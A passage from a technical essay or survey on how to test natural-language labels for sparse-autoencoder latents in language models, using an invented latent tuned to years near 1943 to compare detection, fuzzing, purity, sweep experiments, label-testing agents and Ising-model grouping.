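Neither a score of 0.64 nor one of 0.83 would look unusual. In one of Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the middle half of detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85, with a median of 0.74. A researcher who discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of labels would keep "World War II" in both cases.

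The result changes completely if the negatives are undated passages about the war. With positives from 1941 to 1945, the scorer accepts every positive and every negative, so the score is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.50, no better than guessing. The other labels compare as follows, if the scorer reads "the 1940s" strictly as a range of dates:

| Label | Top positives, random undated negatives | Even positives, random undated negatives | Top positives, undated war negatives | Even positives, negatives from years just outside the range |
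|---|---|---|---|---|
| "World War II" | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| "the 1940s" | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| "years" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "years from 1931 to 1955" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Position label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two rows are identical because a yes-or-no test cannot lower a label's score for having a sharp boundary. It can even give the label with the sharp boundary a higher score. The figures for the position label assume that the scorer says yes to any year inside the range, however faint the expected activation. A more cautious scorer might say yes only to years with an expected activation above half strength, which are the 15 years from 1936 to 1950. The position label would then score 0.80 on evenly spread positives, while "years from 1931 to 1955" would still score 1.00.

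With random negatives, balanced accuracy also barely falls when a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues' formulas imply that adding random inputs to a better-than-chance label lowers its balanced accuracy, but the drop is tiny for a rare latent. If a latent is active on one input in 1,000 and its label is perfect, doubling the number of inputs the label covers lowers balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, a far smaller drop than in ordinary correlation. Balanced accuracy was not among the five metrics that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks.

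### Near-miss negatives

The undated war passages are near-miss negatives because the latent does not activate on them, but a wrong label leads the scorer to accept them. Two kinds of near-miss negatives are useful for a bump-tuned latent.

A *same-topic negative* keeps the subject and changes or removes the value. For the 1943 latent, it could be a battle account without a date or a report on a memorial service in 1995. Such negatives expose labels that name the wrong variable, because a scorer given the label "World War II" would accept both passages, while one given the position label should reject both.

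A *neighbouring-value negative* has a value just outside the latent's range and a different subject, such as a farm report from 1958. It exposes labels that name the right variable but cover too much of it, such as "years". It does not expose the label "World War II", because a scorer with that label correctly rejects the farm report, but does so because the report isn't about the war, not because of its date.

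A farm report from 1950, by contrast, is a positive because the latent is active on it. The label "World War II" misses this report, which lowers the label's recall. A thorough test of this latent needs such off-topic positives as well as both sorts of negative. With positives spread evenly over the 25 years and negatives split equally between the two sorts, "World War II" scores 0.39, "years" scores 0.75, and the position label still scores 1.00.

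Random sampling rarely provides negatives on the same topic. If one passage in 1,000 is an undated account of the war, Paulo and colleagues' 100 random negatives have about a 10% chance of including one, and a mistake on it would lower the label's score by only 0.005. EleutherAI and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives are weak evidence about a label's precision. Paulo and colleagues explain that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random inactive passages seldom contain the tokens that would make the decision hard.

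Researchers can search a corpus for near-misses or have them written for the test. EleutherAI suggested using text embeddings of the labels to find counterexamples. For "World War II", the non-activating passages closest to the label would mostly be about the war, which makes them suitable for this test. But each label would then have its own set of negatives, so to compare two labels fairly, researchers have to score both on the combined sets.

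For a real latent, researchers also have to check each candidate against the recorded activations, because an undated passage is a positive if the latent responds to a date the model infers from it.

### Negatives from latents with similar directions

An automated pipeline can look for hard negatives without anyone guessing which wrong labels are plausible. EleutherAI tried this in 2024, using latents with decoder directions similar to that of the latent under test. It put the results in an appendix because its method did not fully account for latents that are active together.

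Delisle and Tan avoid that problem by using only negatives on which the latent under test is inactive. Their harder negatives are up to 50 such passages on which a latent with a similar decoder direction is active. The positives are up to 50 active passages from all four quarters of the activation distribution. They scored the labels with AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a random active passage above a random inactive one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC penalizes a cautious scorer less than balanced accuracy does, because a passage from 1955 only has to rank above the negatives, not cross a fixed threshold.

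For 100 randomly chosen latents per model, with Qwen2.5-32B as the explainer and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model as the scorer, the results include:

| Model | Random negatives | Harder negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.79 | 0.68 |

When the explainer and scorer swapped roles, the harder negatives lowered the average from 0.76 to 0.68. They therefore removed 30% to 40% of the labels' advantage over guessing. Much of an ordinary detection score seems to come from distinguishing the latent's general subject from unrelated text. The averages can't show how many of the failures involve a continuous variable, since Delisle and Tan did not sort latents by whether they had a tuning curve.

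These negatives would probably come from a tiled latent's neighbours on the curve if many latents covered it, since neighbouring directions would then be nearly parallel. With only a few latents, the neighbours are further apart, and a latent for something else could easily be closer. Michaud and colleagues found a meaningful fraction of latents with very similar neighbours in Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, but few in language models.

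Bhalla and colleagues are more pessimistic because latents on adjacent stretches of a curve need not have similar decoder directions. This could happen with the year helix in Llama 3.1 8B. If the helix makes a full turn every ten years, 1943 and 1953 are on the same side of it and 1948 is on the opposite side, so the latent most similar in direction to one that peaks at 1943 might peak a decade away.

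*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two latents can have the same direction and no similarity in activity, or perpendicular directions and perfectly similar activity, even in an autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs exactly. These cases are constructed extremes, so they show that similarity of direction guarantees nothing about similarity of activity, but they don't show that direction is usually a poor guide.

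McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, which instead chooses as neighbours the latents whose active passages overlap most with those of the latent under test. Overlap is measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of passages on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. A judge then compares pairs of passages, one from the latent and one from a neighbour, and the score is the share of pairs in which the label fits the latent's own passage better.

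This method would find the invented latent's neighbours. A latent of the same shape centred on 1955 is active from 1943 to 1967. The two latents share 13 of the 37 years they cover together, a Jaccard similarity of 0.35. Suppose each pair contains one passage on which only the 1943 latent is active (1931 to 1942) and one on which only the neighbour is active (1956 to 1967). The label "World War II" fits the right passage better only for 1939 to 1942, a third of the pairs. Against a neighbour centred on 1931, it does so only for 1944 and 1945, a sixth of the pairs. Its average score is 0.25, compared with 1.00 for the position label and zero for "years", which fits both passages equally well.

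The negatives do not lower the score for "World War II" here, because the label correctly excludes 1960. The score is low because the pairs leave out every passage on which the neighbour is also active, which moves the positives away from the war years. Delisle and Tan's method changes only the negatives. If those came from the 1955 latent, they would lower the score for "years" but leave the score for "World War II" unchanged.

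Negatives drawn from a similar latent would show that the topic label is wrong only if that latent responded to the war itself. GPT-2 small has a latent that is active on the words "World War II". If its direction were close enough to that of a year latent, the negatives would include passages about the war that do not activate the year latent. This is plausible because the 2024 study of calendar words in GPT-2 found that the directions of many topic latents encode a date, but nobody seems to have tested it.

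### What the marks give away in fuzzing

In a typical fuzzing test for the 1943 latent, positive examples have "1943" marked, and negative examples have random words marked in unrelated passages. Any label that mentions the war, the decade or years in general would pass, because a random word such as "cheese" doesn't fit any of them.

One advantage of EleutherAI's original version was that its negatives were active passages with marks on the wrong tokens. A dispatch from 1943 could appear with a mark on "tanks", and a scorer that took "World War II" as a topic would wrongly accept that mark. But if a 32-token dispatch contains three words related to the war and one random mark, the mark falls on one of those words only about 10% of the time, and the label still scores 0.95. EleutherAI also found that its scorer was very bad at recognising wrongly marked passages in general, and suspected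 that the task was too hard for it.

Passages that name several years make fuzzing more useful. Under the prompt that Paulo and colleagues published, the scorer should accept a passage only if every marked token fits the label. A scorer with the label "World War II" should therefore reject the sentence about the mill when 1936 and 1943 are marked, even though the marks are correct. The result also depends on which tokens are marked. According to Chen, Neuronpedia's code marks tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, which would leave out 1953, with an activation of 0.25.

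Chen also found that the marks can reveal the correct answer. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for an autoencoder in GPT-2 small use 20 active and five inactive passages for each latent. The active passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the middle token in 91.3% of them. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and the text and accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked. Over 1,001 runs covering 500 random latents, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had scored the labels reached 0.838.

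The stored runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from Neuronpedia's code and inferred which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. A wrong inference would affect only the positions of the marks in the inactive passages. If those positions were random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear.

A second rule avoids this uncertainty because it uses only the number of marks. Inactive passages averaged 3.6 marks and active ones averaged 1.9, and the rule based on this difference scored 0.969. On a much smaller set of runs for Gemma 2 2B, the same approach scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models.

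The current version of EleutherAI's own tool has a similar flaw. In every inactive 32-token passage, it marks the token at one fixed position, which is rarely marked in active passages. Rejecting every passage with a mark there gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. The tool also uses the same random seed to select passages for the explainer and for the test, so 10 of the 50 active test passages for each latent had already appeared in the explainer's prompt. For a bump-tuned latent, this overlap would inflate the score of a label that fits only the explainer's examples.

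These findings don't prove that the language models used the shortcuts. Each scorer usually answered correctly on the passages where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, though it saw only 16 of them. The scorers may have used the number of marks, since they did somewhat better on the latents for which the rule based on that number did better. Whether or not they used either shortcut, a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can score 0.97 on the same passages.

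Chen derived a remedy but did not implement it. If the marks in inactive passages follow the same distribution as those in active passages, no rule based only on the marks can beat 0.5 on average. The scorer would then have to rely on the label, but not on the parts of it that matter for a tuning curve. Because the marks would still fall on unrelated words, the label "World War II" would still pass. A test for the 1943 latent also needs a mark on "1960" in a farm report or on "retreat" in an undated battle account.

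### How far the corpus and the random draw move a score

Even a well-designed test may give different results on different passages. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this variation for simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth metric, purity. They used autoencoders for Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. In one experiment, they used four corpora: the Pile and C4 (both general text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. In another, they made five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that most strongly activated each latent.

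Purity comes from *FADE*, which combines it with three other metrics because a single metric can mislead. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the label: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. The method discards the passages rated 1 and ranks the rest by the latent's activation, from highest to lowest. For each passage rated 2, it computes the share of passages ranked at or above it that are rated 2. The purity score is the average of these shares.

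Discarding ratings of 1 matters for a bump-tuned latent, because a scorer with the position label might well give a 1 to a farm report from 1950, a year on the side of the curve. The test would then exclude that passage. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes labels in a structured language instead of free text, follows the same procedure.

Purity also barely penalises a label for being too narrow. A sample might contain one passage for each of the invented latent's 25 years and 75 silent passages on other subjects. The five strongest passages name war years, so the share is 1 for each of them. It falls to six out of seven at 1940, which ties with 1946, and to seven out of nine at 1939, which ties with 1947. "World War II" therefore gets a purity of 0.95, although its recall is only 0.28. If seven of the silent passages are instead undated war accounts, its purity falls to 0.54.

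To measure stability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. They treat values above 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor:

| Metric | Across corpora, Pythia | Across corpora, Apertus | Across draws, Pythia | Across draws, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
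| Detection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Purity | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

For one Pythia latent, five draws produced nearly identical labels, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 while the detection score stayed at 0.65. Rewording a label affected most metrics much less. Across paraphrases, detection had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus, but fuzzing had only 0.24 and 0.27.

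The low values for detection may make its scores look less stable than they are. Across the five draws on Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, and most latents scored within about 0.06 of that average. When scores are this close together, small errors are enough to change the order of the latents, which is still a problem for anyone who uses the scores to pick out badly labelled ones. The average simulation score varied much more, from −0.12 to 0.52.

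Part of this instability could come from wrong labels. Suppose the invented latent has 200 active passages, eight for each year, and a detection test draws ten positives from the 100 strongest. Those 100 cover roughly 1937 to 1949, and 56 of them name a war year. Most draws would contain four to seven war passages, so the label "World War II" would usually score between 0.70 and 0.85. The position label would score 1.00 every time. A score that changes a lot from one draw to the next can therefore be a sign that the label covers only part of the latent's range.

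A stable score doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. If every draw took its positive examples from 1941 to 1945 and its negatives from random undated passages, "World War II" would score 1.00 on every draw.

Differences between corpora are harder to interpret because, as van der Ben and colleagues note, a latent may be more relevant to one kind of text than another. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. The researchers wrote a new label for each corpus and scored it on that same corpus, so a farming label from agricultural reports and "World War II" from general web text could both score well for the same latent. Scoring each label on the other's corpus would expose the conflict.

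## Testing a topic label against a position label

A researcher who doubts the label "World War II" can write texts that vary the year and the topic separately, and record when the latent is active. This avoids having to find the right passages in a corpus. Testing one latent takes a few hundred short texts.

### Sweeping the year

The test starts with a sentence template such as "The date is year 1943". The researcher fills in every year from 1900 to 1999, runs the model on each version, and records the latent's highest activation on the year or any text after it. Averaging the results for each year across several differently worded templates gives the tuning curve.

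Two readings from the plot are enough for a position label: the peak and the distance from it at which the activation has halved. For a bell curve, that distance is 1.18 standard deviations, or about seven years for the invented 1943 latent. Its label could be "years near 1943, half as strong at 1936 and 1950".

A latent for "the 1940s" would instead have a roughly constant activation from 1940 to 1949 and drop sharply on either side. A latent for the war might not activate for any year, since no template mentions the war. It might also activate for 1939 to 1945 because the model associates those years with the war, but then the activation should drop steeply after 1945. The invented latent's activation falls only from 0.95 in 1945 to 0.88 in 1946. That difference could be hard to see in noisy data, so the sweep alone may not show which label is right.

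The sweep has to include every year over a long range. A sweep in ten-year steps from 1900 would miss a latent for years ending in 3, because it would test only years ending in 0. A sweep of every year from 1938 to 1948 would show only one peak, at 1943.

A latent can appear tuned to a range of years because of how the model tokenises them. GPT-2 has a single token for 1943, Llama 3.1 splits it into "194" and "3", and Gemma 2 splits it into four digits. In Llama 3.1, a latent that only detects the token "194" would be active throughout the 1940s and look like a decade latent. Two simple controls are to write the year in words ("nineteen forty-three") and to use the same digits for something else ("1943 metres"). A latent that tracks the year should be active for the words but not the metres, while a token detector should show the reverse pattern.

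The main limitation is that someone must first suspect the right variable, because a sweep over years does not test for temperature. Each run of the model gives the activations of every latent in the autoencoder, so one set of 100 sentences is enough to produce a tuning curve for all of them. A laboratory could therefore sweep a standard list of variables (years, temperatures, prices, ages, distances) across a whole dictionary, though it would miss any variable not on the list. With tens of thousands of curves, some will look tuned by chance, so the promising ones need a second sweep with new templates.

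### Crossing the year with the topic

The next set of passages varies the year and the topic independently. Two topics, each with and without a year near 1943, make a two-by-two design. A battle from 1812 is a useful addition, because it separates this war from war in general and 1943 from years in general. With 1 for active and 0 for silent, five kinds of latent would behave as follows:

| Passage | Years near 1943 | World War II as a topic | War in general | Any year | War and a year near 1943 |
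|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime battle, dated 1943 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same battle, undated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Table of milk prices for 1943 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Battle of 1812, dated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Table of milk prices, undated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No two columns are the same, so these passages can in principle tell the five apart, but each row needs perhaps 20 versions because any one passage could contain an unrelated trigger. The sweep is also needed to separate "years near 1943" from "World War II" read as shorthand for 1939 to 1945, since both give the first column in this design.

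The undated battle is the hardest passage to write, because a name such as Normandy can reveal the date. An invented battle with no real places, generals or weapons is safer. The reverse test uses a sentence that implies the year without stating it or mentioning the war. For example, the musical *Oklahoma!* opened on Broadway in 1943, so the sentence could describe its opening night. If a latent is active on that sentence but not on the invented battle, it probably tracks the date.

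Some latents may activate only when both the year and the topic are present. An encoder adds up evidence and subtracts a threshold. Suppose a year near 1943 contributes 0.6, a war context contributes 0.6, and the threshold is 0.8. The dated battle then gives an activation of 0.4, and every other passage gives zero. The right label for this latent would be "accounts of war dated near 1943" rather than "World War II" or "years near 1943".

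With a threshold of 0.5, the same latent would have an activation of 0.7 on the dated battle and 0.1 on both the undated battle and the 1943 milk prices. A simple measure of such a mixture is

dated battle − undated battle − dated milk prices + undated milk prices.

It is zero for a latent that responds only to the year or only to the topic. It is 0.4 with the higher threshold and 0.5 with the lower one.

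The topic can also change the apparent width of a tuning curve. Suppose the year's contribution follows the invented latent's bell curve, the threshold is 0.5, and a war context adds 0.3. The latent would be active from 1936 to 1950 in farm reports and from 1933 to 1953 in war accounts. The full sweep is therefore worth running twice, once in each kind of passage.

### From templates to ordinary text

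A latent that responds to something in ordinary text may not respond to it in a short artificial sentence. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cropped each latent's activating passages to about 21 tokens and ran the model again on the snippets. They dropped a latent if more than a tenth of its snippets no longer activated it. In Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, this removed 51% of the latents they examined in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. A template such as "The date is year 1943" is even shorter, so a flat line in a sweep across years is weak evidence that a latent doesn't respond to the year.

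Artificial prompts can also create a response. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried well over a thousand generated prompts on each of a set of latents that had never activated in Neuronpedia's data. They activated 62% of those from the residual stream. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and one other token. Some of these latents may respond to real but rare text, but a bump in a template sweep could still come from a response that hardly ever occurs in normal use.

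The last step is therefore to repeat the measurement in natural text. The researcher can use a program to collect corpus passages that state a year, then plot activation against the year separately for passages with and without war vocabulary. If the two curves coincide, the latent tracks the year. If only the war passages show a response, the latent activates only when the topic is present. A higher and wider curve for the war passages would suggest a mixture like the one above. The curves will be rough around years that rarely appear in print, because there will be few passages for those years, especially ones that don't mention the war.

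Another option is to change only the year in natural passages, much as the character-count study rewrapped real prose at different widths. This keeps the context realistic, but some substitutions produce nonsense, such as tanks in 1812, and the model may react to that.

### Measuring sensitivity with generated text

Researchers already use language models to write many test passages, though not to vary a quantity. Tian and colleagues measured a latent's sensitivity, meaning how reliably it is active on texts similar to its activating examples. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples, chosen by the same rule as in *SAEBench*, and had it write ten new texts. They scored sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated the latent.

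Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Among the latents that passed the cropping test, it was between 0.92 and 0.94 in the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries and between 0.85 and 0.87 in the largest. Smaller autoencoders of seven types showed the same trend. Of the 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts.

Poor imitation is an unlikely explanation for most of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent. Tian and colleagues had annotators rate texts without knowing where they came from, and the annotators judged 79% of these failed texts "indistinguishable" from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples themselves. The samples were small (62 and 24 texts).

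Tian and colleagues deliberately left labels out of the prompt, which makes sense because the share of texts that activate a latent depends on how narrow the label is. Suppose a latent responds only to harmful requests that involve weapons. Many texts written from the label "harmful requests" will fail to activate it, but nearly all texts written from "requests for weapons" will activate it. In the same way, nearly all texts written from "battles of 1943" would activate the invented latent, even though the label covers only one topic and one of the latent's 25 years.

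Leaving out the label doesn't help much with a bump, because about 12 of the invented latent's 15 examples would come from the war years. The prompt requires the new texts to be "neither more diverse nor more uniform" than the examples, so most of them would presumably have wartime dates too. The latent would be active on nearly all of them and get a sensitivity close to 1, regardless of its activation on 1950. The test would reveal the problem only if the writer thought the war was what the examples had in common and left out the dates.

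A latent could sometimes have low sensitivity because it is tuned to one stretch of a continuous variable. If larger dictionaries divide the variable into shorter stretches, more of the generated texts will fall just outside a latent's stretch, and annotators who judge by theme may not notice a date that is a few years off. This might explain part of the decline in sensitivity with dictionary size, but the published data can't show how much. Tian and colleagues counted only whether a latent was active, and they suggest using activation strength in future work.

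### Rewarding labels for strong activations

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using generated text to train the explainer. The explainer receives the latent's decoder direction, injected into one of its own early layers, instead of example passages. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. Then it proposes six labels for each latent, and another model writes four short texts for each label. A label's reward is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces. The explainer trains on pairs of labels, learning to prefer the one with the higher reward, and the whole process runs twice.

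The resulting labels are good by most measures. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the sentences written from them activated the latent at more than half its recorded maximum, compared with 34% for Neuronpedia's default labels. He and colleagues also had three people use the labels to tell a text that activated the latent from a similar one that didn't. The three participants averaged 43.7 correct answers out of 50 with the trained explainer's labels, 40.7 with labels from Claude and 31 with Neuronpedia's defaults.

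For a bump-tuned latent, though, this reward is biased. The table below applies it to the invented latent, assuming that each text states one year and that every year the label covers is equally likely. The last column gives the share of texts above half of the maximum, the threshold in He and colleagues' main test.

| Label | Years in the texts | Average reward | Share above half |
|---|---|---|---|
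| "World War II" | 1939 to 1945 | 0.99 | 100% |
| "the 1940s" | 1940 to 1949 | 0.98 | 100% |
| "years from 1931 to 1955" | 1931 to 1955 | 0.88 | 60% |
| "years" | 1900 to 1999 | 0.45 | 15% |
| "years near 1943", with or without a width | 1943 only | 1.00 | 100% |

The reward correctly gives "years" a low score. But it scores "World War II" higher than the label that correctly gives the latent's full range. It also counts only the best of four texts, so most failures don't lower the score. Even if half of the war texts gave no year at all, "World War II" would still average 0.90. A label that names the peak scores highest, as it should, but adding the width doesn't raise its score.

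The push towards the peak is an inference from how the reward works, since He and colleagues didn't test latents with known tuning curves. One of their experiments gives it some support. When they raised the number of candidate labels from two to six, the texts activated the latents more strongly, but the labels became worse at describing the latents' effects on the model's output. He and colleagues attribute this to the winning labels having narrower meanings, and describe a trade-off between maximum activation and "broad semantic fidelity".

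The evaluation wouldn't catch the narrowing on the input side because it compares strongly activating texts with texts that, according to the prompt, should be completely unrelated to the label. A reward for matching target activations, such as 1.00 for 1943 and 0.51 for 1950, would suit a tuning curve better.

### Agents that test their own labels

Since 2025, several groups have built agents that write a label, test it on new text and revise it. In principle, an agent like this could run the whole procedure above.

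Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, start from a latent's ten strongest examples and have GPT-5 propose four explanations. The agent writes a test sentence for each explanation, checks the activation, and accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another sentence. In all 12 combinations of model and layer, sentences written from the final labels activated the latents more often than sentences written from Neuronpedia's labels, though the comparison covered only ten latents per layer. Neuronpedia labeled one latent as negative contractions ending in "n't", but the agent found no activation on "won't" and "don't" and narrowed the label to "can't". A latent that activates on 1943 could be tested the same way, by trying 1950 and 1960.

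*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes such boundary tests part of the score. Its agent writes prompts that should activate the latent and prompts that are close in meaning but shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so a label must do well on both kinds of test to score well. On 100 latents in Gemma 2 2B, this agent scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for Han and colleagues' agent.

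If the invented latent were labeled "World War II", the agent might choose the Korean War as a nearby topic that should not activate it. But the latent's activation on 1951 is 0.41, so the test would probably fail and the agent would learn that the label is wrong. It could then revise the label to "mid-twentieth-century wars", which fits every result so far. To find the real variable, the agent would have to test text that keeps the year but doesn't mention the war, and the general instruction to test nearby meanings doesn't lead it to do that.

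Liu and colleagues' agent also has a tool that comes close to a sweep. It inserts every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and lists the tokens that activate the latent. In GPT-2 it would insert most years, because they are single tokens. Liu and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 2B and a Qwen3 model, both of which split numbers into digits, so it never inserted a whole year. The tool should be simple to extend to numbers made of several tokens.

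The evidence for a third agent is weaker than it looks. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests each hypothesis on 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 matched controls, then ranks the hypotheses on seven metrics. A refined label beat the original for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent refined labels for up to four rounds, and the original counted as beaten if any refined label ranked higher. If the original and four refined labels were equally good, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

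Parkhamchuk and Payne tested an agent that could sample examples from across the activation range, write pairs of texts that differ in one element, and try to disprove its own hypothesis. On 27 latents, its labels averaged 81.6% on standard scores, slightly below the 83.8% for EleutherAI's ordinary pipeline. Labels by human experts, who could also run experiments, averaged only 67.6%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the scorer gives careful labels lower scores, and one of their examples is convincing. The ordinary pipeline's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. A human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date", and specified the active word in each phrase, scored 59%. A position label contains similar qualifications. An agent might work out that a latent peaks at 1943 and fades by 1930 and 1956, then leave the fading out of the label because that raises the score.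 Parkhamchuk and Payne saw their agent drift towards the style that scored well, and in one run it spent 45 attempts rewording a label without investigating further.

No published test of these four agents appears to sweep a continuous quantity. Their experiments vary words, topics, languages and grammatical forms. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent costs between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, so it would make more sense to sweep the common variables first and give the agent the resulting curves.

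### What a latent's output can add

All the tests so far concern the text that activates a latent. A label can also describe what the latent makes the model write. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats such a description as a separate hypothesis that needs its own test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two ways of getting such descriptions. One lists the tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes. The other amplifies the latent while the model runs and records which tokens become more likely. Both usually described the latent's effect on the output better than labels from activating examples did, but described its inputs less well. Combining all three sources worked best overall. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, the share of descriptions that passed rose from 57% to 67% on the input test and from 49% to 65% on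 the output test.

The input test is lenient. A description passes if the latent's average activation is higher on five texts written to activate it than on five neutral texts. "World War II" would pass for the invented latent if just one of its five texts mentioned 1943 and the neutral texts mentioned no year in the latent's range.

Paulo and colleagues score descriptions of output with a method they call intervention scoring. The model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the latent amplified. A scorer then reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the description:

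S = average of [log p(description | amplified text) − log p(description | normal text)]

A high S means the amplified text makes the description much easier to guess. Paulo and colleagues compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's predictions, because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat one obvious theme. They introduced the method for latents with no simple pattern in their inputs, such as one that makes the model write about reputation.

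Intervention scoring could easily favour the wrong label for the 1943 latent. If amplifying the latent makes the model write "1943", the next few sentences will often be about the war, because that is what usually follows the date in the training text. The description "World War II" would then score well even if the latent were connected to the war only through the year.

A more controlled version would use a prompt such as "The dairy opened in" and compare the probability of every possible year with and without amplification. This would give an output tuning curve. A rise that fades smoothly on both sides of 1943 would support a position label, while one that stops abruptly after 1945 would suggest that the war is the right label. The amplification should stay within the latent's normal range. For a topic latent, a higher activation can mean more of the topic, but this latent's maximum already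 means exactly 1943, so it is unclear what three times that value would mean.

Lists of promoted tokens are also poorly suited to continuous variables, because a value may have no token of its own. In Gemma 2, the lists can contain single digits but not a year, and no model has a token for "45 characters since the last line break". Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may struggle with positional latents for this reason.

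Liu and colleagues examined 215 latents for which they had reliable descriptions of both what the latent responds to and what it promotes. The two descriptions expressed different concepts for 71% of them. For example, one latent responds to tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu and Puglia. Latent 9626 could be similar, if it responds to the war and promotes years.

Promoted tokens can still suggest which variable to sweep. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 2B that was labeled "References to political events and milestones" based on its activating examples, but the tokens it promotes concern days, weeks, weekends and months. The latent may respond to politics and predict a date, or it may respond to time expressions that are common in political news. Sweeping days and months through sentences about politics and about gardening would help distinguish these two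 explanations.

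## Labelling groups of latents

A sweep over years can correct one latent's label, but the corrected label still leaves out the other latents that respond to the same years. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should interpret the whole set of latents that together cover a variable's range, because only the set traces the variable's shape. They also built a pipeline that searches for such sets without a predefined list of variables.

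### From on-off patterns to groups

The pipeline uses only a record of which latents are active at the same time, not the text. It starts by replacing every activation with +1 if the latent is active and −1 if it is inactive. For the invented 1943 latent, 1943 and 1953 then both become +1, so the record keeps the range of years that activate the latent but loses the peak.

The next step fits a pairwise Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets:

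p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

Here s is a pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each latent, and the first sum runs over all pairs. The field h_i reflects how often latent i is active overall. The coupling J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. It is zero if neither latent helps to predict the other once the states of all the other latents are known.

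This makes couplings more useful than raw counts. A latent that is active almost everywhere coincides with every other latent, but its field accounts for that. If two latents coincide only because each coincides with a third, their coupling should be near zero.

Fitting the couplings exactly would require summing over every possible on-off pattern, which is impossible with thousands of latents. Bhalla and colleagues instead choose the couplings that best predict each latent's state from the states of the others, with a penalty on the couplings to limit overfitting. The penalty matters because the autoencoder they used for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 latents, which form about 537 million pairs.

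The third step treats the latents as a network in which the absolute value of each coupling is the strength of a link. The Louvain algorithm divides this network into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them.

Finally, the researchers run a principal component analysis on each group to find the directions along which its activations vary most. If a few directions account for most of the variance, the group may represent a low-dimensional shape such as a line or a ring.

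This last check suits overlapping latents better than strictly separate ones. For example, suppose seven weekday latents are each active at the same strength on their own day and inactive on the other six. Their activations form seven equally distant points that vary equally in six directions, so the check would find no small set of main directions, even though the days form a circle. Goodfire describes a slightly different version of the check, based on the space that the latents' directions span. Seven latents whose directions lie in one plane would pass that version.

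### Why neighbours can have negative couplings

Latents on the same scale often exclude each other. If the "Tuesday" latent is active on a word, the "Wednesday" latent usually isn't, so a method that linked only latents that are active together would separate them. The pipeline uses absolute values, so it also links latents that strongly exclude each other.

The invented latent shows how the sign depends on overlap. Give it two neighbours of the same shape, with peaks at 1931 and 1955, and suppose the data consist of one passage for each year from 1900 to 1999. For two latents considered on their own, the coupling is

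J = ¼ ln[(both active × neither active) / (only the first active × only the second active)].

| Pair of peaks | Both active | Only one active | Neither active | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 and 1955 | 13 years | 24 years | 63 years | +0.43 |
| 1931 and 1955 | 1 year | 48 years | 51 years | −0.61 |

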